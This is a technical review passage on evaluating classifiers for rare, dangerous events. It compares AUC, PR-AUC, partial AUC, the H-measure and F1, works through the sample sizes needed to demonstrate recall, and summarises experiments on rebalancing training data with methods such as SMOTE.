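When two classifiers' ROC curves cross, comparing them by AUC can give a very different result from comparing them by PR-AUC. In an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, one classifier has an AUC of 0.813 and a PR-AUC of 0.514, while another has an AUC of 0.875 and a PR-AUC of 0.038. The first ranks over half of the positives near the top. The second has a larger AUC, so it must have better recall at some higher false-alarm rates. The better choice depends on how many false alarms the users can accept.

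Davis and Goadrich also showed that PR-AUC is easy to miscalculate. Joining distant points on a precision-recall curve with straight lines can make it far too high. In one example, this gave 0.50 when the correct value was 0.031.

#### Evidence for precision-recall plots

*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) compares two simulated classifiers that both have an AUC of 0.8. One places more positives among its highest scores, which gives it a higher PR-AUC. With a tenfold increase in negatives, the other classifier's precision at 50% recall falls from about 75% to 25%, while its ROC curve stays the same.

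They then retested five programs that search for genes for microRNAs, short molecules that help regulate other genes. On data with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, RNAmicro had the best AUC, 0.886, but a PR-AUC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUC, 0.772, but its PR-AUC was about twice as high, at 0.106. Random guessing would give a PR-AUC of about 0.008. MiRFinder would probably have been the better choice for a biologist who could test only a few candidates.

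#### The theorem against PR-AUC's general superiority

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that rarity alone is not a reason to prefer PR-AUC. They proved that the two metrics can be written in nearly the same form. For each positive, set the threshold at its score, and call the false-alarm rate there *f* and the share of all cases above the threshold *a*. With an event rate of *p*, and averaging over the positives:

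AUC = 1 − average of *f*

PR-AUC = 1 − (1 − *p*) × average of (*f*/*a*)

The division by *a* is the only difference that depends on the model. Few cases have very high scores, so *a* is small for those cases, and dividing by it gives errors among them more weight.

If a negative scores just above a positive, swapping them raises AUC by the same amount wherever the pair is in the ranking, but raises PR-AUC more when the pair is near the top.

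PR-AUC can reward an improvement near the top of the ranking far more than one lower down. In a set of 1,000 cases with ten positives, moving the highest-ranked positive from second place to first raises PR-AUC by 0.05, while moving the lowest-ranked positive from 500th place to 499th raises it by 0.000004. Either move raises AUC by 0.0001. A developer who selects models by PR-AUC will therefore tend to favour improvements among positives that already have high scores.

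Choosing models by PR-AUC can put groups with a lower event rate at a disadvantage. McDermott and colleagues proved that, if a model's probabilities are accurate for such a group and its event rate is low enough, the swap in the ranking that most improves PR-AUC will almost certainly be in the other group. They also simulated groups with event rates of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly chose the best of 15 random changes to the ranking. Choosing by AUC improved the ranking in both groups, while choosing by PR-AUC made it worse in the 1% group. But each group had only 100 cases, so the 1% group had about one positive.

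Results on four real datasets were weaker. They were mixed where the groups had similar event rates. PR-AUC increasingly favoured the group with more events as the difference in event rates grew, but the effect was mild.

The researchers also searched over 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed PR-AUC is better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source, and 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. Authors most often cited Davis and Goadrich, who recommended precision-recall curves but did not say that the area under them was a better metric.

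McDermott and colleagues recommend AUC when missing an event is very harmful, as in early cancer screening. They argue that users will then choose a low threshold, so the positives that matter most are those with low scores. This is sound if the users can handle the extra alarms. If they can check only the top 1% of cases, moving a positive from the bottom half of the ranking to the top 20% raises AUC, but the case is still missed.

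#### The defence of AUC

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reject the claim that imbalance inflates AUC. They simulated three classifiers with normal score distributions, each on 10,000 cases, of which 50%, 10% or 1% were positive. On average, only PR-AUC changed with the event rate. Subtracting the chance level from PR-AUC, or dividing by it, did not remove this dependence, because the event rate affects each classifier's PR-AUC differently.

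They drew the opposite conclusion from Saito and Rehmsmeier, based on the same finding. AUC is suitable for comparing results from datasets with different event rates. PR-AUC describes performance at one event rate, so it is informative about use in service only if the test set has the same event rate as in service.

Adding easy negatives can still raise AUC. When Richardson and colleagues added negatives with very low scores to an antibody dataset, AUC rose while PR-AUC stayed the same. For example, if a classifier has an AUC of 0.75 and its developers add nine obviously harmless cases for every existing negative, its AUC becomes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.75, or 0.975. It still raises as many false alarms as before at any threshold high enough to exclude the new cases. An AUC from a dataset full of obviously harmless cases may therefore be a poor measure of performance on difficult ones.

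#### Three datasets with rare events

Imani, Joudaki and colleagues (2026), in *Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data*, advise against using AUC as the main metric when fewer than 3% of cases are positive. They tested 20 combinations of learning algorithm and rebalancing method on each of three datasets, covering card fraud, yeast proteins and ozone pollution. They then compared how different metrics ranked the combinations, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between the rankings by AUC and by the Matthews correlation coefficient was 0.05 for fraud, 0.04 for yeast and −0.25 for ozone.

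In the fraud data, two versions of logistic regression, trained with different rebalancing methods, both had an AUC of 0.968, but one raised 2,019 false alarms and the other 6,595. A model trained with a different algorithm and no rebalancing raised five false alarms.

This shows that AUC is not enough to judge a working system, but the two models may still have ranked cases well. Imani and colleagues used fixed thresholds, and training on rebalanced data raises a model's scores. Correcting the scores or moving the threshold could have removed many of the false alarms without changing AUC.

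Comparing AUC with PR-AUC gives better evidence about ranking, because neither metric depends on a threshold. The correlation between them was 0.34 for fraud, 0.11 for yeast and 0.05 for ozone. The yeast and ozone correlations are uncertain because the yeast data had only 20 positives and the ozone data only 57.

Parts of Imani and colleagues' theoretical case are wrong. They say that comparisons between pairs of negatives dominate AUC, but AUC compares only positives with negatives. They also say Davis and Goadrich proved that PR-AUC is strictly more informative when positives are rare, but Davis and Goadrich did not prove this. The advice to report other metrics alongside AUC does not depend on these arguments. Ventura, Andrade and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from clinical data in *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* (2026), and found that AUC was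 insufficient even with rebalancing.

### Metrics that use a false-alarm limit

Partial AUC includes only the part of the ROC curve below a chosen false-alarm rate. Richardson and colleagues used a limit of 10%, then rescaled the area so that guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Like full AUC, partial AUC does not change with the event rate. It also distinguished two simulated classifiers with the same full AUC, one of which had many more positives among its highest scores.

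On the antibody data, an advanced model had an AUC of 0.89 and a simple one had 0.87, a gap of 0.02. The gap in partial AUC was 0.07.

Using partial AUC means assuming that the limit is realistic and that every false-alarm rate below it matters equally. Richardson and colleagues suggest using the highest rate that users would accept, and changing the usual 10% limit only by factors of ten so that studies remain comparable. Their own example shows why 10% may be too high. A researcher can test 100 of 100,000 antibodies, and they suggest that partial AUC up to 10% could help to choose a model. But a 10% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 10,000 antibodies, a hundred times what the researcher can test. For the normal distributions in the table above, average recall is 59% over false-alarm rates up to 10%, but 26% over rates up to 1%.

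Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate is simpler to interpret, but developers need to know the rate at which the system will run, and the metric doesn't measure performance at other rates. It also requires many negatives. With only 1,000, a single case determines the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If staff can check a fixed number of alarms, developers can report recall at that number instead, but they then need the real event rate and the number of cases per day.

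Both metrics combine all positives, so developers who want to detect hidden stratification still need to calculate them for each subgroup.

### Hand's H-measure

The statistician David Hand proposed the H-measure in 2009 to take account of the harm that each kind of error does. Let *c* be the cost of a false alarm and 1 − *c* the cost of a missed event. With an event rate *p*, recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, the average loss per case is:

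loss = *c*(1 − *p*)*f* + (1 − *c*)*p*(1 − *r*)

For each value of *c*, the calculation uses the threshold with the smallest loss. It then averages these losses over a range of values of *c*, using weights the researcher chooses in advance, and converts the result to a score where higher is better.

Hand objects that AUC can be written as a similar average, but with weights that depend on the classifier's own scores. Comparing two classifiers for the same task by AUC therefore applies a different assumption about the harm of a miss to each, although that harm does not depend on which classifier is used. Hand and Anagnostopoulos call this incoherent, but they limit the objection to systems that decide each case by comparing its score with a threshold. The objection does not directly apply when staff check the day's 100 highest-scoring cases, because whether a case is among them depends on the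 other cases.

To use the H-measure, researchers need some idea of the relative harm of misses and false alarms. For those who would rather not choose, Hand originally suggested a standard set of weights, called Beta(2,2), which treats a miss and a false alarm as equally harmful on balance. Researchers working with event rates as low as 0.03% found this unsuitable, since a classifier that never raises an alarm would then lose very little. In 2012 Hand and Anagnostopoulos replaced it with weights that peak where *c* equals the event rate. At one event per 1,000, the weights peak where a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm. Imani and colleagues nevertheless used the older weights for their three datasets.

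The newer weights are also very spread out. At one event per 1,000, about half the weight is on values of *c* for which a miss is less than 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm, and a quarter is on values for which the false alarm is worse. Someone evaluating a warning system for fatal accidents would probably reject those assumptions. Hand and Anagnostopoulos recommend reporting a second result with weights based on the researcher's own estimate of the harms, and they give a formula for concentrating the weights around that estimate.

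Other methods require less detail about costs. *The VOROS* extends the ROC curve into three dimensions so researchers can enter a range of costs instead of exact values. Net benefit (covered later with the design of tests) uses a single stated trade-off between hits and false alarms.

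## How many dangerous events a test needs

Finley caught 28 of 51 tornadoes, a recall of 55%. He might have caught 24 or 33 with the same skill in another spring. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the count reasonably well, and for Finley's recall that range is about 40% to 69%. His 2,752 occasions without a tornado do not narrow the interval, because recall is calculated only from the occasions with one.

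### Intervals for recall

Suppose a classifier catches 18 of the 20 events in its test set, a recall of 90%. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, method, which *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* uses for its tables, gives the range of true recall that could plausibly produce this count. A classifier with a true recall of 68.3% would catch 18 or more events only 2.5% of the time, and one with a true recall of 98.8% would catch 18 or fewer equally rarely. The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 68% to 99%, so the classifier may miss nearly one event in three.

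If the test set also has 20,000 negatives and 200 of them set off an alarm, the false-alarm rate is 1%, with an interval of 0.87% to 1.15%. Another 200,000 negatives would narrow that interval but leave the one for recall unchanged. Narrowing the interval for recall takes more dangerous events. If the classifier catches 180 out of 200, the interval is 85% to 94%.

Medical researchers consider the number of cases when they plan studies. The protocol *PRImary care Management of lower Urinary tract Symptoms in men* describes testing a diagnostic tool for three bladder conditions on 325 men. If recall was 75%, the researchers expected to measure it to within 8 percentage points for the most common condition, with 185 cases, but only to within 14 points for the rarest, with 52.

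*G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, which advises on evaluating tests for an enzyme deficiency, bases a study's size on the number of affected people it must include. If the expected recall is 90%, a confidence interval 10 points wide requires 158 affected people. The study therefore needs 790 participants where 20% of people have the deficiency, and 1,580 where 10% do. If one person in 1,000 had it, the study would need 158,000.

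### When a test finds no misses

A classifier that catches every dangerous event in a test can still miss others. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) addressed surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They recommended a formula often called the rule of three: if something has not happened in *n* cases, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/*n*.

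The rule follows from the chance of a lucky run. A classifier with a miss rate of *m* catches all of *n* events with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 30 events and no misses, the miss rate could still be up to about 10%. (This is a one-sided limit. A two-sided interval like the one for 18 of 20 would extend to 11.6%.)

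The same formula gives the number of events needed to demonstrate a chosen recall. For a recall of 99%, 0.99ⁿ must be at most 0.05, so the classifier must detect 299 events without a miss. If pilots abort 3.5 of every 1,000 landings, a developer would need about 85,000 landings to get 299 aborted ones.

| Recall to demonstrate | Events needed, with no misses | Cases at 3.5 events per 1,000 | Cases at one event per million |
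|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 8,300 | 29 million |
| 95% | 59 | 16,900 | 59 million |
| 99% | 299 | 85,400 | 299 million |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 856,000 | 3 billion |

Good classifiers will often fail such a test. One with a true recall of 99.5% has a 22% chance of catching all 299 events. Developers can allow one miss if they use at least 473 events, or two if they use at least 628.

At one event per million, a service that handles 100,000 cases a day would take about eight years to encounter 299 events. Somebody would also have to find those events without relying on the classifier's alarms, or the misses would go uncounted. Searching accident archives avoids most of the labelling, but it only finds events that have already happened. If the archives hold only 40, a classifier that detects them all could still have a miss rate of about 7%.

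A test needs enough events in each dangerous subgroup to measure recall for that subgroup. The hip-fracture model that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined was tested on 643 fractures, but only 38 were subtle. It caught about 34 of those, which gives an interval of roughly 75% to 97% for its recall on subtle fractures. If one event in ten belongs to the most dangerous kind, demonstrating 99% recall for that kind takes about 2,990 events in total, because about 299 of them must be of that kind.

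### Events that come in clusters

These calculations assume that the events are independent. Ten aborted landings in one storm share the same weather and probably the same runway, so a classifier that detects one will probably detect the others. Several alarms for one patient, or several faults on one aircraft, are related in the same way.

A standard correction divides the number of events by a "design effect":

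effective number = *n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *k* is the average number of events in a cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), 600 data segments come from 30 people, 20 from each, and *ρ* is 0.60. The design effect is 12.4, so the 600 segments provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

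It is therefore better to sample more storms than to sample more landings from each storm. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) compares two ways of sampling 400 texts, assuming a within-person correlation of 0.1 and a measured performance of 90%. The interval extends 4.3 percentage points either side with ten texts from each of 40 people, and 9.3 points with 50 texts from each of eight people.

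Clustering also makes a perfect score easier to get by luck, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out. A classifier with a 1% miss rate has a 5% chance of catching all of 300 independent events. If the events come from 30 storms with ten in each, and the correlation between outcomes within a storm is 0.1, the chance rises to 12% under the beta-binomial model, a common choice for clustered outcomes. The test would need 43 such storms, or 430 events, to bring the chance back to 5%.

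Researchers rarely know the correlation, and a handful of clusters is too few to estimate it well. *Model validation in machine learning* advises treating the number of clusters as the main measure of sample size. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) shows that the effective number can change with the threshold, so a correction made at one threshold may not suit another. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) show with real data in *Beyond Point Estimates* that allowing for clustering can change the conclusion of an evaluation.

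### Why synthetic positives do not help

SMOTE and similar methods can turn 20 real events into 200 rows, but the test still has only 20 real events. The synthetic events resemble the real ones they come from, so they behave like a cluster with an intra-cluster correlation close to 1. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the extreme case, in which all members of a cluster are identical and measuring more than one adds no information.

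If a classifier catches 180 of those 200 rows, the usual formula gives an interval of 85% to 94%. A realistic interval would be closer to the 68% to 99% for 18 of 20. It might need to be even wider, because interpolation fills the space between known events and cannot produce kinds of events that nobody recorded. Synthetic flight diversions, covered below with the aviation studies, raise this problem. Duplicates shared between training and test sets cause a separate problem.

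Simulators can generate situations that are not blends of old records. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends combining statistical tests with simulation, because collecting enough labelled cases takes so long. However, a confidence interval calculated from simulated events accounts only for chance, not for mistakes in the simulator.

### AUC from few positives

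AUC compares every positive with every negative, so 20 positives and 20,000 negatives give 400,000 comparisons. They are far from independent, since each positive appears in 20,000 of them. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula for the resulting uncertainty. For an AUC of *A*, with *P* positives and *N* negatives, the variance is:

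[*A*(1 − *A*) + (*P* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*N* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*PN*)

*Q*₁ is the chance that two random positives both outscore one random negative, and *Q*₂ is the chance that one random positive outscores two random negatives. Hanley and McNeil approximated *Q*₁ as *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ as 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). The standard error is the square root of the variance, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

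For an AUC of 0.90 with 20 positives, the standard error is 0.047 with 200 negatives and 0.046 with 20,000, so the 95% interval is roughly 0.81 to 0.99 in both cases. Adding more negatives makes almost no difference because the variance approaches (*Q*₂ − *A*²)/*P* as their number grows, where *P* is the number of positives. With 200 positives and 20,000 negatives, the standard error falls to 0.015. Hanley and McNeil warned that symmetric intervals are unreliable when AUC is close to 1 and few positive–negative pairs are ranked in the wrong order.

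Comparing two classifiers requires even more events. Hanley and McNeil calculated that researchers need 176 positives and 176 negatives for each classifier to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUCs of 0.825 and 0.90. They need fewer if they test both classifiers on the same cases. In *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, Pollet and McDermott (2026) compared 12 models for hospital records. They required at least 150 cases in the smaller class for randomly generated tasks, but accepted 40 for clinical tasks, where data were scarcer. Their rough guide to the standard error, 1/(2√*n*), gives 0.041 for 150 cases and 0.079 for 40.

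### The limits of testing for very rare failures

Safety engineers reached similar conclusions about software in the early 1990s. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discussed a common requirement that airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. By their figures, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft built to this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

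Suppose an assessor starts with no information about a piece of software's failure rate and then sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failure. The chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), which is 50% when *t* equals *t*₀. For an even chance of no failure in the next 10⁹ hours, the software must first run without failure for 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years.

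An assessor who has very strong reasons for confidence beforehand can manage with less testing. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million more without failure must essentially believe beforehand that the system is that reliable. A good record with earlier projects adds little. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, the expected chance of success next time is 11/12. They attributed the difficulty to a shortage of evidence, which better statistics could not supply.

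In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, calculated how long it would take to test very reliable software. If software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. Projecting reliability from the rate at which programmers remove bugs did not avoid the problem. For one program, they projected that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years.

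Running several separately written programs and taking a vote gives a tiny calculated failure rate if the programs fail independently. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Similarly, two classifiers that each miss 10% of events would jointly miss 1% if their misses were independent, but an event that is hard for one is often hard for the other, so demonstrating 99% recall for the pair still takes 299 events.

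A classifier can work through years of recorded cases in hours, so testing one avoids some of the waiting that testing flight software requires. Butler and Finelli accepted that testing much faster than real time could, in theory, verify very slow systems. But a classifier's test is limited by the small number of dangerous events on record, and faster processing does not add to them.

Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing systems so that nobody has to rely on software so heavily. They cited guidance for the British nuclear industry, under which assessors could never assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A warning system's miss rate is also a rate of failure on demand, with each event as a demand, so demonstrating even that limit would take about 30,000 events without a miss. Certification has partly avoided the question. According to *Software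 Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the avionics software standard gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development metrics because the available methods did not inspire enough confidence.

### What the test data must represent

These figures apply only to the mix of cases in the test. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) illustrates this with GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions resemble the first test and the rest resemble the second, the expected score is 87%. If only half resemble the first, it is 73%. A classifier's recall also depends on the mix of events, so a test on 299 events from summer storms does not establish 99% recall in winter fog.

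The records also need enough detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) compared two kinds of log for a monitor that decides whether to override a self-driving car. One kind separates misses from false alarms, and the other records only "failure". They calculated the lowest confidence that an assessor could justify from each.

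Knowing the type of error made no difference when there were no failures, but it made a large difference after a single failure. In one scenario, an assessor who knew only that a failure had occurred needed about 10¹⁰ further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who also knew the type of error needed about 10¹³, and under weaker starting assumptions no number was enough. A sceptic can suppose that a good monitor would almost never make that type of error, in which case one example is strong evidence that the monitor is bad. An analysis that leaves out the type of error misses this possibility, so it can be too optimistic even when it is meant to be cautious.

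These are worst-case results for invented scenarios. They concern the total error rate, which, like accuracy, can look excellent even if a monitor never intervenes. Salako and Muhammad say their method could be extended to recall.

They also say that labelling is difficult because, when the monitor brakes, nobody sees whether the car would have crashed. Assessors have to reconstruct what would have happened, and they may get it wrong.

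Finally, they relaxed the assumption that successive decisions are independent. As the run of correct decisions grew longer, the confidence an assessor could justify first rose and then fell towards zero, because even an unreliable monitor can have a perfect record over a long spell of easy driving.

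## Experiments on rebalancing the training data

Copying or blending old events adds nothing to a test set, but it might help a model learn. Most published comparisons cannot show whether it does, because developers who rebalance their data often also change the algorithm, the threshold or the metric. A few experiments change only one factor at a time.

### One set of scores, four metrics

The zombie simulation by Wade and colleagues involves no training, so only the class ratio and the metric vary. Each simulated person has one diagnostic reading. Zombies' readings are normally distributed, with a mean of 10.5 and a standard deviation of 2. Humans' readings follow a Rayleigh distribution, which starts at zero, peaks at 3 and has a long tail that overlaps with the zombies' readings. The researchers, from the US Army and Honeywell, chose the Rayleigh distribution because health readings from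 aircraft have a similar shape.

The simulation began with 499 humans per zombie and moved in steps to equal numbers. At each ratio, it drew 1,000 random samples. In each sample, it found the threshold that maximised each of four metrics: accuracy, weighted accuracy (which gives the two classes equal total weight), informedness (recall minus the false-alarm rate) and F1.

With 499 humans for every zombie, average recall was about 0.3 when the threshold maximised accuracy and 1.0 when it maximised informedness. When the threshold maximised F1, recall stayed below 0.9 until there were fewer than five humans for every four zombies. With equal numbers of humans and zombies, all four thresholds gave nearly the same recall, and the error rate was about 5%.

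Small samples explain part of the spread at 499:1. In a second simulation, the team kept that ratio but increased the sample from 1,000 people, only two of them zombies, to 72,000.

| Metric maximised | Recall, 1,000 people | Recall, 72,000 people | False-alarm rate, 72,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informedness | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| Weighted accuracy | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| F1 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.001 |
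| Accuracy | 0.32 | 0.17 | almost 0 |

When a sample contains two zombies, the best threshold for informedness is usually just below the lower of their readings, so recall is perfect in that sample but not in the next one. The gap between informedness and weighted accuracy at 1,000 people is odd, since both should always be highest at the same threshold. It probably comes from the way the program calculated weights or broke ties.

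When the threshold is chosen by F1 or accuracy, the classifier still misses most zombies in the large samples. At 499:1, each extra percentage point in the false-alarm rate adds about five false alarms per zombie, so F1 is highest at a high threshold, even though the classifier then misses more zombies. Ahmadzadeh and Angryk found the same tendency at 49:1, where F1 is high only for classifiers with very few false alarms, and recall barely affects the score of the others.

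Wade and colleagues concluded that informedness and weighted accuracy are better for safety-critical diagnostics, and they called the threshold at equal numbers of zombies and humans the correct one. Whether it is correct depends on how much harm a miss does. Informedness gives the same weight to a percentage point of recall and a percentage point of false-alarm rate, so when humans outnumber zombies 499 to 1, a missed zombie counts as much as 499 false alarms. In a population of 500,000 with 1,000 zombies, the informedness threshold would catch 960 zombies and flag about 30,000 humans. The F1 threshold would catch 420 zombies and flag several hundred humans. A health authority trying to stop an epidemic might accept 30,000 false alarms, but not if it could examine only 1,000 people.

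The Army's helicopter gearbox data had 35 healthy records for each faulty one, so a missed fault lowered informedness 35 times as much as a false alarm did. If healthy and faulty gearbox readings overlapped as much as those in the simulated data, about 31% of alarms would be correct, and a maintenance crew could probably manage that rate.

The engineers preferred informedness because of their experience and used it as their main measure for comparing models. They then judged the 15 finalists against requirements for both recall and the false-alarm rate. The winner also had to outperform the physics-based algorithm already installed in the aircraft. The paper does not report the winner's recall or which model the engineers would have chosen using F1, so the gearbox case is weaker evidence than the simulation.

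Wade and colleagues also point out that oversampling positives before choosing a model or threshold is equivalent to choosing by weighted accuracy. A developer who rebalances the validation data has therefore decided how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, perhaps without realising it.

### The best threshold at very low event rates

Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, asked how the best threshold moves as the event rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. The metrics included F1, balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). MCC is the ordinary correlation between alarms and events, with each coded as 1 or 0. *Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data* gives it in terms of true and false positives (TP, FP) and true and false negatives (TN, FN):

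MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 if every prediction is correct and −1 if every prediction is wrong. Finley's score is (28 × 2,680 − 72 × 23) / √(100 × 51 × 2,752 × 2,703) ≈ 0.38.

Nikolopoulos drew scores between 0 and 1 from fixed distributions for positives and negatives and repeated each simulation 2,000 times. With moderate overlap between the classes, the best threshold ranged from 0.55 to 0.99 for F1, from 0.53 to 0.99 for MCC and from 0.24 to 0.60 for balanced accuracy.

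Some of this movement is chance, because the rarest settings had only 20 positives. The paper's theory implies that the best threshold for balanced accuracy does not depend on the event rate. For these distributions it is about 0.39, so the reported range for balanced accuracy must come from the small samples.

However, the best threshold for F1 does rise as events become rarer. Calculated directly from the distributions, it goes from about 0.62 at one event in 100 to 0.88 at one in a million, and recall at that threshold falls from 54% to 5%. Few users could work with that threshold, or with the one that maximizes balanced accuracy, which keeps recall at 91% but has a false-alarm rate of 8%. At one event in a million, that rate would produce nearly 90,000 false alarms for each event caught.

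The same drift occurred on consumer loans, of which 6.6% went into default. Nikolopoulos removed defaults from the test set until they made up 0.1% of it, which left 42 defaults. Across these default rates, the threshold that gave the best F1 varied from 0.16 to 0.71, although the model and its scores stayed the same.

The paper proposes a metric whose best threshold does not depend on the event rate: recall / (*α* × false-alarm rate + 1 − *α*). The user sets *α*, between 0 and 1, according to how much false alarms matter. A stable threshold is desirable if missing an event does more harm as events become rarer, which Nikolopoulos argues is true of financial crises. If a miss always does the same harm, the threshold on a fixed set of scores should rise as events become rarer.

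The metric can also lead to a different threshold than a direct calculation of costs. For a lender that considers a missed default 20 times as bad as a false alarm, using the metric gave a threshold of about 1%, while Elkan's rule gives 1 in 21, or 4.8%, if the probabilities are accurate.

### Logistic regression after rebalancing

*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) compared logistic regression trained on the original data with logistic regression trained on three balanced versions, made by dropping negatives, duplicating positives or using SMOTE. The simulations covered 24 combinations of sample size, number of predictors and event rate, with 2,000 runs of each and a test set of 100,000 cases.

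Rebalancing never raised the median AUC. Dropping negatives often lowered it, especially when events were rare and the training set was small. A training set of 2,500 cases with a 1% event rate has about 25 positives, so dropping negatives until the classes are balanced leaves about 50 cases. Ordinary logistic regression with 24 predictors could not produce stable estimates from so few cases.

All three methods made the predicted risks far too high. At a 1% event rate, they overstated the odds of an event by a factor of 90 or more, about what one would expect from changing the odds in the training data from 1:99 to 1:1. Re-estimating one constant in the model on the original data corrected the average prediction in nearly every scenario. SMOTE, and to a lesser extent duplication, also made predictions too extreme, which re-estimating the constant cannot correct.

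The same paper includes a real example, diagnosing ovarian cancer in 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour, 20% of whom had a malignant one. AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without rebalancing. At a threshold of 0.5, the model trained without rebalancing had a recall of about 30% and a specificity of 96%. Either rebalancing the training data or lowering the threshold to 0.192, the share of cancers in the training set, gave a recall of 69–75% and a specificity of 74–78%.

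The rebalanced models caught about as many cancers as the unbalanced model, but only the unbalanced model gave realistic risk estimates. The rebalanced models would have given a woman with a 20% chance of cancer an estimate of about 50%. If doctors had referred every patient with an estimated risk above 30% to a specialist, using the rebalanced models would have been worse than referring nobody, given the relative harms of missed cancers and unnecessary referrals that a 30% threshold implies.

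These experiments used only logistic regression and event rates of at least 1%. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) extends them to several algorithms by repeating published clinical prediction tasks with and without rebalancing. Rebalancing commonly made the predicted probabilities less accurate, including when it did not improve the ranking of patients.

### Weak and strong algorithms

The benefit of rebalancing depends heavily on the learning algorithm. *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?* (Elor and Averbuch-Elor, 2022) compared seven algorithms on 73 datasets. It tested simple duplication, SMOTE and three related methods, applying them only to the training data, and repeated each experiment seven times with different splits.

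SMOTE raised the average AUC of a small neural network from 0.673 to 0.804, and also helped support vector machines and single decision trees. It did not help XGBoost or CatBoost, two strong algorithms that combine many small decision trees. CatBoost's AUC was 0.889 on the original data and 0.887 with SMOTE. Even with rebalancing, none of the weaker algorithms matched CatBoost on the original data.

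The results for F1 show why SMOTE can look useful even with a strong algorithm:

| Algorithm | Original data, threshold 0.5 | SMOTE, threshold 0.5 | Original data, tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.188 | 0.411 | 0.303 |
| Decision tree | 0.443 | 0.462 | 0.471 |
| XGBoost | 0.436 | 0.513 | 0.515 |
| CatBoost | 0.444 | 0.529 | 0.532 |

With the threshold fixed at 0.5, SMOTE improved CatBoost considerably, but choosing the threshold on the validation set gave the same improvement without any synthetic cases. For the neural network, SMOTE gave a larger improvement than a better threshold could.

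SMOTE's good reputation may also come from the way researchers choose its settings. SMOTE and its variants appeared to help every algorithm when Elor and Averbuch-Elor picked the settings that worked best on the test data, but the advantage disappeared for XGBoost and CatBoost when they picked settings on the validation data. They note that an earlier comparison of 85 rebalancing methods used weak algorithms and settings chosen on the test data.

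Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, found a similar gap between the results reported by a method's inventors and those of independent researchers. In papers proposing a new method, the new method beat SMOTE in 79% of comparisons, excluding ties. Independent studies found that such gains shrink with strong algorithms and tuned thresholds. Some of SMOTE's apparent benefit in applied work may also come from applying it before splitting the data, an error covered in the next section.

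#### Evidence from very rare events

Many of these datasets are only moderately imbalanced, and results for very rare events conflict. *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* (2024) compared rebalancing methods by PR-AUC, using tuned random forest, logistic regression and LightGBM models. Leaving the data unchanged was competitive on most datasets, but rebalancing improved results on the extremely imbalanced ones. The paper also proved that SMOTE with default settings increasingly reproduces the original positives as the dataset grows, which may explain why SMOTE often does no better than duplicating positives.

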